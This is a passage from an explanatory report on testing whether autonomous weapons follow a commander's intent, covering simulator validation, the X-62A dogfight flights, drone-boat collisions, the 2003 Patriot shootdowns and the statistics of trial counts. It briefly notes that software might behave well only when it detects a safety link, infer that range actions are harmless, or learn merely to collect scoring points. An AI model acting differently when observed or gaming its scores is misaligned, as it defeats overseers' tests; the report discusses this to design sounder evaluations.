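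Accreditation for one purpose doesn't cover another. A simulator accredited for training crews, or for testing the boat in open water, needs a new accreditation before testers use it to evaluate call-backs in a crowded harbour. The earlier work can make this quicker, because officials can concentrate on what has changed.

The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment shows how long all this can take. In 2015 the programme office moved the work from Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, to a government team, and DOT&E then recorded repeated delays. The test plan required 64 simulated missions against modern threats in realistic numbers. The simulator was already more than three years late when DOT&E reported that it would not be ready in 2020. The team finished the missions on 21 September 2023, according to Military Times' *F-35 program finishes years late tests needed for full production*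 (2023).

Aviacionline's *F-35 moves towards full-rate production after Joint Simulation Environment accreditation* (2023) reported the accreditation about a month later. The 2024 manual requires accreditation before the runs that count, unless the Pentagon's test director grants a waiver. This order makes sense because officials who have already seen the results may find it harder to reject the simulator that produced them.

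### Comparing the simulator with live data

A simulator can be accurate in some respects and misleading in others. Motion is the easiest part to check. Testers can have the real boat make a full-speed turn, repeat the turn in the simulator with the same wind and current, and compare the two tracks. Physical laws can also justify some predictions for speeds between those they tested.

Sensors are harder to simulate because real ones pick up spray, glare and stray reflections. GTRI, a research institute at Georgia Tech, found that data from the F-35 simulator were less noisy than data from flight tests. It compared individual components as well as the combined picture from all the aircraft's sensors. Both comparisons matter for the patrol boat. Its simulated camera and radar might each be accurate enough alone, but at sea, spray can cause errors in both at once. A simulator that treats those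 errors as unrelated would make agreement between the two sensors seem more reliable than it is.

Small live samples can make a poor simulator look accurate. The simulation guidebook describes tests that assume simulated and live results do not differ unless the data contradict this strongly enough. Suppose the simulator predicts that the boat will detect a small craft in 90% of attempts, and the real boat succeeds in 7 out of 10. A boat with a true detection rate of 90% would succeed 7 times or fewer in about 7% of such trials, so the result misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With 70 detections in 100 attempts, there would be little doubt that the simulator was wrong. Officials should therefore ask how large an error the live trials could have detected, as well as whether they found one.

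More simulated runs can't correct a flaw in the simulation itself. Manual 5000.102 distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as samples accumulate, from systematic uncertainty, which doesn't. If the simulated camera detects people too easily, a million runs will produce a precise but wrong result. Where testers have no live data, the manual tells them to present the results with their limitations, and the lack of data may prevent accreditation.

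Human behaviour often falls into that category. A fisherman who hears a warning may stop, flee, or steer towards the patrol boat to protest. Testers can record how volunteers react, but volunteers know they won't be attacked, and enemy crews won't take part. Under Instruction 5000.61, the Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a model represents foreign forces accurately, and each military service has the final say on models of its own forces. The instruction names no equivalent authority for civilians, although mistakes about them could be the most serious.

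Testers can avoid some of this modelling by putting real people in the simulation. AFOTEC, the US Air Force's operational test centre, describes how the F-35's simulation environment links simulators so that pilots can fly together. For the patrol boat, local skippers could steer simulated fishing boats while an officer answers the call-backs. But people work in real time and get tired, so testers would save these runs for the most informative cases.

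The commander's purpose is the hardest thing to simulate because there is nothing physical to compare it with. A simulator can predict whether a wreck would close the channel, and the harbour authority can confirm the depth. But whether closing the channel is worse than losing part of the breakwater depends on what the commander wants that night. In I-Connect007's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts*, DARPA's Matt Turek argues that developers of self-driving cars can build fixed risk values into a simulator because the rules of the road don't change, but a commander's intent changes from one scenario to the next.

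It's safer to have the simulator compute the consequences of the boat's actions and have a panel of commanders judge them. Engineers could instead write the commander's purpose into the simulator as points, with 100 for saving a ferry and minus 60 for blocking the channel. But if the boat trained on those points, a test that uses them will show only that it learned to collect them.

### Generated scenarios and digital twins

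A digital twin is a model of one particular system that engineers keep up to date with data from the real one. A twin of the patrol boat might include its worn rudder and current software version, which makes it useful for checking an update before the boat sails. The twin doesn't make the simulated fishermen or enemy any more realistic. Manual 5000.102 applies the same validation rules to digital twins as to other models.

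Writing scenarios by hand is slow, so researchers are trying to generate them automatically. DARPA's ASIMOV programme, described in *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values*, asks contractors to build prototype environments that produce many variations of a scenario at increasing levels of ethical difficulty. DARPA calls adherence to the commander's intent "a key facet" of the work, and its solicitation lists developmental and operational testers as the intended users.

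DARPA's *ASIMOV approaches* lists seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin, RTX and the University of New South Wales. Duality AI (2025), which makes digital-twin software, announced that it was working with two of them. The University of New South Wales shares its project, "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems", with Arizona State University, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025).

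A common scale of difficulty would be valuable, because a boat that passes 95% of easy cases may be worse than one that passes 70% of hard ones. But someone has to decide what makes a case hard. *White paper* suggests that large AI models could help generate scenarios and construct test oracles. If similar models write the cases, grade the answers and steer the boat, they may all miss the same problem. People should at least write some of the cases and grade a sample of the answers.

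Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, propose a way to grade thousands of generated situations when no commander has time to review them all. People would design measures of ethically important attributes before the simulation, and afterwards choose among the few options it returns. During the simulation, software would combine the measures using automatically calculated weights. The paper assumes that someone has already found acceptable measures, which may be the hardest part.

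Its use case is synthetic. An autonomous weapon meets an approaching armoured formation in two scenarios, one dominated by the need to protect friendly troops and the other more ethically complex. The paper describes a digital twin of the weapon in a generated environment, but the researchers drew 1,200 samples from a probability distribution as a stand-in for the simulator. They scored two attributes, force protection and proportionality, and tried three ways of weighting them. A higher score means that the scenario is more favourable for using the weapon:

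| Basis of the weights | Force protection | Proportionality | Troop-protection scenario | Ethically complex scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How each attribute's variability is spread across the scenarios | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| How that spread compares with the other attribute's | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| How far the spread differs from an expert's estimate | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

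Adding the expert's estimate reversed the ranking, which Akay and colleagues take as evidence that human judgment matters. But the third method gives an attribute more weight the further the samples depart from the expert's estimate, regardless of how much the expert cares about that attribute. If the expert had predicted the proportionality figures exactly, proportionality would have received no weight.

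According to the paper, an attribute should count for less if it varies by a similar amount in every scenario, but the first method's formula gives such an attribute the most weight. Before using weights like these to guide a search for difficult cases, testers could ask several commanders to rank a small sample of the generated situations and check whether the software ranks them similarly.

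## Live trials and what operations have revealed

Live trials can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as a camera lens that crusts over with salt after three hours at sea. They are also slow, expensive and dangerous, so testers proceed in steps, giving up some realism at each step to keep people safe.

### From the laboratory to an exercise

Live testing begins indoors, where engineers connect the boat's real computer to a simulated radar and camera and check whether the software still decides in time on the processor that will go to sea. They can then install the software on a surrogate, a vehicle that stands in for the final one. For aircraft, the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook suggests moving from simulated physics to small, cheap drones, then to a modified fighter, and finally to the aircraft the force plans to use. Even a foam hobby plane can supply the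 software with real motion data. If the patrol boat's software fails on a surrogate workboat, the navy loses the workboat instead of its prototype. But the workboat may turn more slowly or carry worse sensors than the prototype, so a good result on one may not hold for the other.

For live, virtual and constructive (LVC) testing, the guidebook advises starting with mostly simulated forces and adding people and real equipment as the system matures. Testers could stage the blocked-channel conflict this way, using the real patrol boat and simulated attack craft, without risking a real wreck. However, the simulated craft never pass in front of the boat's camera, so the run tests the boat's decisions more than its ability to detect other craft.

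| Step | What it adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory hardware | The real computer, with its delays and limits | Weather, waves and real sensor errors |
| Surrogate vessel | Real motion, spray and radio | The final boat's handling, sensors and breakdowns |
| LVC test | Many attackers at once, and a person who answers call-backs | Attackers that the boat has to see for itself |
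| Instrumented range | Real target craft, which the range tracks independently | Bystanders who know nothing of the trial, unlimited jamming, live fire near people |
| Exercise with sailors | Tired and busy crews who use the boat in their own way | An enemy who is trying to win at any cost |

For safety, range officers keep a radio link to the boat so they can stop it if it runs out of control, even in a trial of how it behaves with no link. If the mission software can detect that link, the boat is not really out of contact, and its good behaviour may depend on a signal that would be absent in war. Range officers can avoid this by putting the emergency stop on a separate radio that the software can't detect.

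If a safety officer uses that radio to halt the boat as it turns towards a crewed fishing vessel, nobody learns whether the boat would have broken off by itself. Testers should decide beforehand how to score such a run. They could count it as a failure unless the log shows that the boat had already begun to turn away, which would keep them from explaining away the worst moments of the trial.

Testers cannot let a boat fire near volunteers, so they record its "fire" command instead of firing a gun. They have to hide this substitution from the software, which might otherwise learn or infer that its actions on the range cause no harm. Jamming also requires permission because it can disrupt nearby civilian ships and aircraft. A range trial may therefore include only ten minutes of jamming on a few frequencies, whereas the boat would face it all night near an enemy coast.

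Many of the trials that reach the news are experiments, and the guidebook states that an experiment "is not about certification". An experiment is meant to discover unknowns. Its plan may have no firm requirements, and its criteria for success may change along the way. This is a sound way to explore a new technology, but an official who reads that an experiment succeeded should find out what would have counted as failure and whether anyone wrote that down before the experiment began.

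### Air Combat Evolution, from simulator to F-16

The best-documented program to go through these steps is Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which DARPA began in 2019. It aimed to build pilots' trust in combat autonomy, using close-range dogfights as the test problem.

DARPA started with a contest in simulation. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built a simulated arena that ran faster than real time and supplied opponents of increasing skill, from one that flew straight and level to one trained by playing against earlier copies of itself. Eight teams entered software, and in August 2020 a small company, Heron Systems, beat Lockheed Martin in the final by 16 kills to 4. Heron's software then won all five engagements against a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course, who flew with a virtual-reality headset.

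DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the winners had unrealistic advantages, including "perfect state information", which meant the software always knew where the opponent was and how it was moving. According to Defense News (2024), developers had also not yet trained the software to follow the safety rules that bind pilots in training, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. Heron's software won largely through aggressive and very accurate head-on gun attacks, so some of its margin may have come from taking risks that a pilot in a real aircraft would refuse.

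DARPA had planned to fly small drones next, but it skipped them, saving a year or more, and went straight to the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, counts 12 AI flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, shared between ACE and one of the laboratory's own programmes. The jet flew against simulated opponents. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), programme manager Ryan Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The announcement doesn't describe the differences. For a tester, they would be among the most useful findings from the flights, because they would show which simulated results to distrust.

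In September 2023 the X-62A flew for two weeks against an F-16 with a human pilot. The flights began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose passes. In these, the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in little more than a second.

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the Air Force's own account, reports 21 test flights in total and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Defense News also reports 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places all 21 before the dogfights began. The Air Force's total is the safer figure, though it does not specify how many of the flights were against the crewed F-16.

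Two pilots sat in the X-62A and switched between AI agents. They could disconnect the AI at any moment but never had to during the dogfights. Engineers had also added software "safety trips" to keep the jet within its flight limits and away from the ground and other aircraft. Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems in 2021, was one of the companies whose software flew. Its *Autonomy for the World* mentions criteria for breaking off a fight, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet.

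According to a DARPA video quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, no training rules were violated during the campaign. The AI may have kept to the rules by itself, or the safety trips may have corrected it just in time. The public accounts don't report how often the trips activated, which matters for any later aircraft that carries the same AI with different trips. Engineers also reprogrammed the agents almost daily, so the 21 flights tested a series of different versions, most of which can have flown only a few times.

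The officials declined to say who won the dogfights, and Hefron cited classification. He said the purpose was to show that the Air Force could test such agents safely. In May 2024 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A for an hour against another crewed F-16. Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard flew against*, reported only about two dozen similar flights since the first dogfight. Copp also reported that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots, but gave no scores for those fights. Kendall said afterwards that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, a decision his flight had not tested.

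### What the dogfights left untested

Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force Test Pilot School, told reporters that dogfighting suited the programme partly because its training rules and its criteria for success and failure are so well understood. This gave the testers a ready-made oracle. Intent has no such oracle, so the flights were a good test of learned flight control but a poor test of intent.

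In every published description of the fights, the AI's task was to get into a winning position while staying within the rules. A test of intent would need fights in which winning was the wrong thing to do. The opponent might lure the X-62A away from bombers it was supposed to protect, or might turn out to be a friendly aircraft with a broken radio. Nothing in the public record indicates that ACE flew such cases.

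The AI also did not have to work out whom it was fighting. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, Search (2025), an Air Force test pilot, explains that the X-62A's agents received the data they needed directly from the other aircraft instead of from sensors. Those data might be fewer than 100 numbers describing the opponent, whereas real sensors produce megabits per second and can raise false alarms or lose a target against the sky. Search also points out that the flights did not include contested environments or uncooperative opponents.

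The published results don't include call-backs either. The two pilots in the cockpit could take control, but that tests whether people notice trouble, not whether the software can detect that its orders no longer fit the situation. There could therefore be zero takeovers even if the software had no way to request help.

Supporters draw wider conclusions. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said in the DARPA video that every lesson "applies to every task you can give to an autonomous system". He is probably right about test methods. The engineers learned how to load new software beside the runway, confine it with independent limits, and build up from safe manoeuvres to dangerous ones, and the patrol boat's testers could do the same. Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's co-founder, went further, telling The War Zone that such software lets aircraft "execute the commander's intent" without a remote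 pilot or communications, and that his company's fighter software won 99.9% of engagements. Even if correct, that win rate doesn't show whether the software would give up a fight for the sake of the mission.

Valpiani was cautious about the flights' progress, saying there was no civil or military pathway to certify machine-learning agents for systems on which flight safety depends.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft in 2026

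The X-62A has since become a surrogate for the uncrewed fighters the Air Force is developing. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI* reports that Lockheed Martin announced a test of AI-controlled missile evasion in February 2026. Two more trials followed in April.

In the trial called HAVE HEAT, the jet carried an infrared sensor, and its AI used the live readings to intercept a crewed T-38 trainer. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated inputs, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that humans had locked on to the targets in the 2024 dogfights, while the AI did so itself in the new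 tests (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*).

This closes part of the gap that Search described. But the published accounts don't give the number of attempts, so the success rate can't be calculated from the 27 intercepts. The trial they describe had only one kind of target, which the AI was supposed to intercept. To test judgment, the Air Force could send up a second aircraft that resembles the T-38 in infrared but that the AI has been ordered to leave alone.

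The other trial, HAVE HOLIDAYS, bears more directly on following orders. In *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades, aligns human researchers*, Kohler writes that it tested safety rules "to prevent autonomous vehicles from violating user-established operational limits", and that a third-party developer supplied one of the AI agents aboard. This looks like a live test of a permission envelope. However, the Air Force account doesn't mention call-backs or give any results for the rules, such as how many times the agent tried to cross a limit, whether the rules stopped it each time, or what the aircraft did next.

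The Air Force is now fitting a new radar to the X-62A and expects more elaborate tests to resume in early 2027. The uncrewed fighters themselves, known as Collaborative Combat Aircraft, are meant to be semi-autonomous and to take direction from crewed jets. Their call-backs would go to a pilot who is also flying and perhaps fighting, so trials need to measure that pilot's workload and the mistakes made by both pilot and drone.

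### Breaching obstacles at Fort Bragg

Clearing a path through mines and wire under fire is among the most dangerous jobs in an army. From 17 to 28 August 2026, soldiers and developers worked together at Fort Bragg in North Carolina to see how much of that job machines could take over. The Army's 20th Engineer Brigade managed the exercise as part of its Sandhills project (Allums, *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield*, 2026). The brigade's commander told reporters that the days of a soldier running forward with a grapnel hook were gone (Axios, *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"*, 2026).

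The trial applied autonomous trucks, robotic breaching payloads, drone swarms, mine detectors and counter-drone tools to one problem, according to Oliverio (2026) in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*. Soldiers flew small drones along routes they had planned. One pickup truck placed an explosive line charge, which then cleared a path. Biesecker, in *Interview with Col. Burges and Col. Monaghan on Recent Army Sandhills Autonomous*, notes that this was the first time the project, begun in late 2022, had included a counter-drone system. An earlier event in June focused on securing the data links and networks that the machines need, according to Hernandez in *20th Engineer Brigade Sandhills Project*.

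This was designed as an experiment, and it mainly produced feedback from soldiers and companies. The Army does not appear to have published any count of call-backs or of departures from orders. The counter-drone turret could have supplied some numbers, because it had to request a human's authorisation each time before firing. Testers could have timed the answers and counted the needless requests. They couldn't have learned how the turret would behave with the authority to fire alone, because it had no opportunity to go ahead when it should have asked first.

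A breaching trial could test whether an autonomous truck follows the commander's intent by making small changes to the script. For example, the order might be to open a lane by dawn so that tanks can reach a village. During the night, a drone finds an undefended road to the village. The truck could still blast the lane with its line charge as ordered, but the explosion would alert the enemy for no benefit. Testers would record whether the truck held its charge and reported. They would also repeat the trial with the road mined, in which case the truck should blast the lane.

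In July 2026 the Army also selected four companies to build breaching prototypes that operators can control from beyond line of sight, and it plans to assess the unit that uses them in early 2027. Links over such distances will fail more often than links across a test range, so the assessment is a good place to start counting call-backs. It will also have to account for machines that depend on each other. Oliverio cites two retired soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, who argue that autonomy becomes important only when a brigade has enough systems to change how it fights. In such a brigade, a drone's misreading of the order could spread to the trucks behind it, and testing one vehicle at a time would miss the error.

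### Drone boats that stalled and collided

Some recent trials have revealed more basic problems. In August 2025 Reuters reported that a drone boat had stalled unexpectedly during a US Navy test off California in July. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit the stalled boat's side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Rival American companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats. StratNews Global's *US Navy’s Drone Fleet To Counter China Faces Major Setbacks* describes a separate test some weeks earlier, in which a BlackSea vessel under tow suddenly accelerated and the captain of the support boat towing it ended up in the water.

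TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025), which summarises the Reuters report, mentions software problems, communication failures, human error and a need for better coordination between the boats' onboard systems and external software. These details reveal little about whether the boats can follow a commander's intent, because any commander would want to prevent one boat from running over another. Public reports don't include the boats' orders or show whether either boat requested help before the collision.

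A stopped boat can block a channel, and the collision shows that other drone boats may run into it. If the patrol boat stops whenever it is unsure, testers need to know what is moving behind it and to include runs in which several boats lose their links at once. The towing accident suggests that planners also need to consider boats under tow, which are easy to overlook. A towed boat should not be able to start its own mission, so "under tow" needs to be an operating state with almost nothing in its permission envelope.

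The collision had not been public before Reuters reported it, relying on videos it had obtained and a dozen people familiar with the programme. Other developers could have used the data from these test failures. If failures become known only through leaks, the public record will make the trials look better than they were.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A Patriot radar later locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the radar. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

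Official inquiries found that the 2003 Patriot firings had more causes than the technical glitch Breaking Defense has described. According to the British board of inquiry, Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence. The classification rules covered many such missiles from around the world and were not tailored to the threat from Iraq. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a relayed link to headquarters and a poor picture of the airspace. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms.

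The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its own study in January 2005. It judged that Patriot had done well against ballistic missiles and identified three shortcomings:

- The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft by exchanging coded signals performed very poorly.
- Patriot, airborne radar aircraft and Navy ships did not share a common picture of the sky, although planners tended to assume that they did.
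- Patriot's largely automatic way of operating, together with its displays and software, suited a heavy missile attack better than the war its crews were in. The Army had trained operators to trust the software.

The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. That may be right, but a human crew approved the shot at the Tornado, so operators' training and information would have to change along with their authority.

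Testing had missed part of the problem, but at least one of the main causes was already known when the Army went to war. The board wrote that the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a thorough fix.

The other causes were harder to find on a range. The board counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of the war, and nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. If the system mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms in those 30 days, almost half the number of real missiles. A range trial with 100 friendly passes would have about a 1% chance of revealing that error. Testers who expected waves of enemy missiles would also have had little reason to fly many friendly aircraft at once, or to cut a battery off from its headquarters while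 they did so.

The purpose of the Patriot crews' commanders was obvious. They wanted to stop the missiles without killing their own pilots. The weapon could still act against that purpose because its rules relied on assumptions about the war that were no longer true. A weapon designed to follow intent will also rely on such assumptions, and fewer of them will be written down. Testers can look for them by reversing the expected conditions, for instance by running the patrol boat through a night with 200 fishing boats and no attackers.

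American rules now permit a similar situation. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 extended the exemption from senior review to defensive weapons supervised remotely over a network. If the network fails and no supervisor is on site, such a weapon may still fire. That could save a base during a missile attack or repeat the events of 2003 with nobody in the battery to question the computer.

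### Combat use as evidence

The reliable information outsiders have about Ukraine falls short of proving that autonomous weapons work, though the war is often cited as proof. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a former Army aviation officer who interviewed members of the Ukrainian armed forces describes the low-cost drones there as semi-autonomous and concludes that drone autonomy in general still requires significant pilot involvement. In the most familiar arrangement, a pilot chooses the target and software steers the last stretch if jamming cuts the link. The drone's success shows that the software can track a moving vehicle, but not that it can assess whether hitting the vehicle still serves the commander's intent, because a person has already made that decision.

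Reports of drones that choose their own targets are harder to check. Investigators can find a camera and a powerful processor in the wreckage, but these don't reveal whether a person picked the target. Writers also use the same words for very different degrees of independence, as in the two CSIS statements about Russia and full autonomy.

Combat's great advantage over trials is that the enemy, the jamming, the decoys and the fear are all real. A weapon that fails in those conditions has a fault that matters. Successes are much harder to interpret, because forces seldom publish how many weapons they launched, what each was supposed to do, or what happened to the rest.

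Suppose a unit launches 1,000 drones in a month, and 300 send back video of a hit. Jamming, flat batteries and enemy fire probably explain most of the other 700. But if 30 of those lost drones attacked a civilian van or a friendly position after their links went dead, nobody watching the screens would know. The unit could truthfully report 300 hits and the manufacturer could publish the 20 best videos, but these records wouldn't show whether the weapon had ever attacked wrongly, even if it had done so dozens of times.

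Records are most likely to be missing from the flights that would best show whether a drone followed its commander's intent. The jamming that forces a drone to act alone also stops it from reporting what it did. When a drone destroys itself on impact, its log is lost, so a reusable vehicle such as the patrol boat can provide better evidence if it returns.

Even an accurate count of hits can mislead. Steckler writes that AI data-processing tools have greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran without producing strategic success. People still made those targeting decisions, so the example does not show how well autonomous weapons perform, but it illustrates why a count of strikes is a poor measure of whether the commander's purpose was achieved.

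The Patriot cases left unusually good records because the victims were allies. Two governments knew which aircraft they had lost, and both investigated. If the same misclassification had brought down an unidentified aircraft on the Iraqi side, it might have been recorded as a successful interception. Mistakes that harm neither a force's own people nor its allies are less likely to be investigated, so a force that relies on inquiries to find its mistakes will undercount them.

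A force that wants to use combat as evidence has to start keeping records before launch. It would save the order and the software version, list every weapon launched, store each weapon's requests and the answers, and have someone outside the unit establish what each weapon hit. Where nobody can find out, the entry should read "unknown" and stay in the total. In the example above, the record would then show 300 hits and 700 unknowns, rather than only the 300 hits on video. Testers could also use the recorded times and places of link failures to recreate those conditions on a range, with recording equipment that survives.

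## How many trials are enough

A complete and honest record of trials can still be too short to support a claimed success rate. If the patrol boat gets through 30 live trials without missing a call-back, its maker can truthfully report a 100% success rate, but a boat that misses one call-back in 20 would have about a 21% chance of doing the same. Readers therefore need to know how many trials the boat faced and which failure rates the results rule out.

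### Counting trials without a failure

Let *p* be the share of necessary call-backs that the boat misses. It gets one trial right with probability 1 − *p*. If no trial affects another, it gets *n* in a row right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually want this probability to be 5% or less before they dismiss luck as an explanation:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Solving for *n* gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small. If the boat fails once or twice, testers need more trials to support the same claim:

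| Claim about the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Testers can then state the claim with 95% confidence. According to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), this means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the boat is good enough, because that probability would also depend on what people knew about the boat beforehand.

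A plan that allows no failures is the shortest, but it rejects many good boats. A boat that misses 0.5% of call-backs, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a miss. Under a plan that allows two failures in 628 trials, its chance of passing rises to 39%. Officials should choose the plan before the first trial, or they may be tempted to allow one more failure after a disappointing result.

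When a system does fail, the same reasoning gives a range for its failure rate. System A missed 10 of its 40 call-backs, or 25%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 41%.

### Building rare cases and reweighting them

Only decisions that should go to a human can reveal a missed call-back. If these make up 4% of all decisions, testers would need about 7,475 ordinary decisions to collect 299 of them. It's far quicker to build the cases on purpose, but the built set will contain a different mix from real patrols, so testers have to reweight the results. Suppose they build 100 cases of each of three kinds:

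| Kind of case | Missed call-backs in 100 built cases | Expected share of real call-back cases |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked channel | 20 | 5% |
| Person in the water | 2 | 80% |
| Two ferries under attack at once | 5 | 15% |

The boat missed 27 of 300 call-backs, or 9%. Weighted by how often each kind of call-back should occur, the miss rate is 0.05 × 20% + 0.80 × 2% + 0.15 × 5%, or about 3.4%. A report should also include the rate for each kind, because the average hides a serious weakness in the channel.

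Importance sampling applies the same idea to automatically generated runs. The simulator makes dangerous conditions more common than they really are, and testers multiply each result by

weight = probability of the conditions in service / probability of the conditions in the test.

If smoke occurs on 1% of real patrols but in 50% of simulated ones, each smoky run gets a weight of 0.02 and each clear run a weight of 1.98. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes how engineers use this method to estimate the chance of two aircraft nearly colliding. They simulate dangerous encounters disproportionately often, then reweight the results to correct the bias. The estimate is not a guarantee, because the method doesn't cover every possible scenario.

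The method can fail badly if testers make an important condition too rare. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies rare outputs of language models, warns that the weights can then become extremely large and the estimate can collapse. Suppose fog and a dead radar coincide on 1% of real patrols but in only one in 10,000 simulated runs. Each such run has a weight of 100. In a test of 10,000 runs, there is a 37% chance that the combination never appears and is left out of the estimate. If it appears once and the boat fails, that run adds one percentage point to the estimated failure rate.

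### Comparing simulated and live runs

Ten failures in 10,000 simulated runs suggest a failure rate of 0.1%. The 95% interval is narrow, from about 0.05% to 0.18%, but it applies only to the boat in the simulator. Thirty live runs without a failure show, on their own, only that the failure rate at sea is probably below 9.5%. That result is consistent with the simulated rate, but also with a rate 50 times as high.

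If the boat fails once in those 30 live runs, testers have reason to doubt the simulator. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. This isn't the probability that the simulator is right, and the failure could still be bad luck. But the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook says that when accurate tests contradict large batches of simulated runs, the cause is usually a flaw in the simulation's models or assumptions. Testers should recreate the failed run in the simulator and find where the simulated and live runs differ.

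The Department of Defense's simulation guidebook recommends checking predicted probabilities against live results. If a simulator predicts success in 40% of attempts, 20 live attempts should produce about eight successes. This works for common events, but if a simulator predicts failure in 0.1% of runs, the expected number of failures in 30 live runs is 0.03. Testers will almost certainly see none, whether the simulator is right or somewhat underestimates the failure rate.

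Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combined the two kinds of evidence by pairing live trials with simulated copies. Their method, in its simplest form, is

corrected rate = simulated rate + average difference between live and simulated results in the pairs.

If the patrol boat failed one of 30 live runs and passed all 30 simulated copies of those runs, the corrected failure rate would be 0.1% + 1/30, or about 3.4%. Nearly all of that rate would come from the one live failure.

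In the experiments, a robot arm picked up toy kitchen items and other objects. With 60 paired trials and at least several hundred extra simulations, the method reduced the number of physical trials needed for an equally precise result by 20% to 25%. There was no reduction when the researchers chose starting positions for which simulated and real scores were uncorrelated. Even with a better simulator, extra simulations stopped helping once the remaining uncertainty came from differences between simulation and reality.

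That limit is severe for rare failures. If 30 live runs and their simulated copies all succeed, testers can be 95% confident only that the simulator misses a live failure in fewer than 9.5% of runs. More simulated runs won't lower that figure. Testers can learn more from each pair by also comparing measurements that vary from run to run, such as how far the boat was from the target when it asked for help. Close agreement gives testers more reason to trust the simulator, but it doesn't directly measure how often the boat fails.

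### What Bayesian methods add

Bayesian methods start with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate is before a trial, and update it with the results. The prior can come from simulated runs, but someone has to decide how much weight to give a simulated run compared with a live one.

Suppose testers initially consider every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. They then add the 10,000 simulated runs, counting each as a fraction of a live run, and finally add the 30 live runs. The table gives the rate that the boat has a 95% probability of staying below:

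| Value of one simulated run | No failures in 30 live runs | One failure in 30 live runs |
|---|---|---|
| One live run | 0.17% | 0.18% |
| A tenth of a live run | 0.46% | 0.61% |
| A hundredth of a live run | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Nothing | 9.2% | 14.4% |

With no live failures, the result varies more than fiftyfold depending on the value given to a simulated run, and 30 clean live runs can't show which value is right. The top row is the most dangerous because it assumes a simulated run is as informative as a live run at sea, so a live failure that casts doubt on the simulator barely changes the result. Testers can let the value of a simulated run fall when live results disagree with the simulator, but they need enough live runs to detect a disagreement. Officials should see the result for several values, along with the evidence for the one the testers prefer.

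Earlier trials can also supply a prior. DOT&E's *Bayesian Methods* allows testers to use operationally relevant developmental tests this way, and requires a Bayesian test plan to determine what information to use. Using earlier tests is sensible if they were run under similar conditions.

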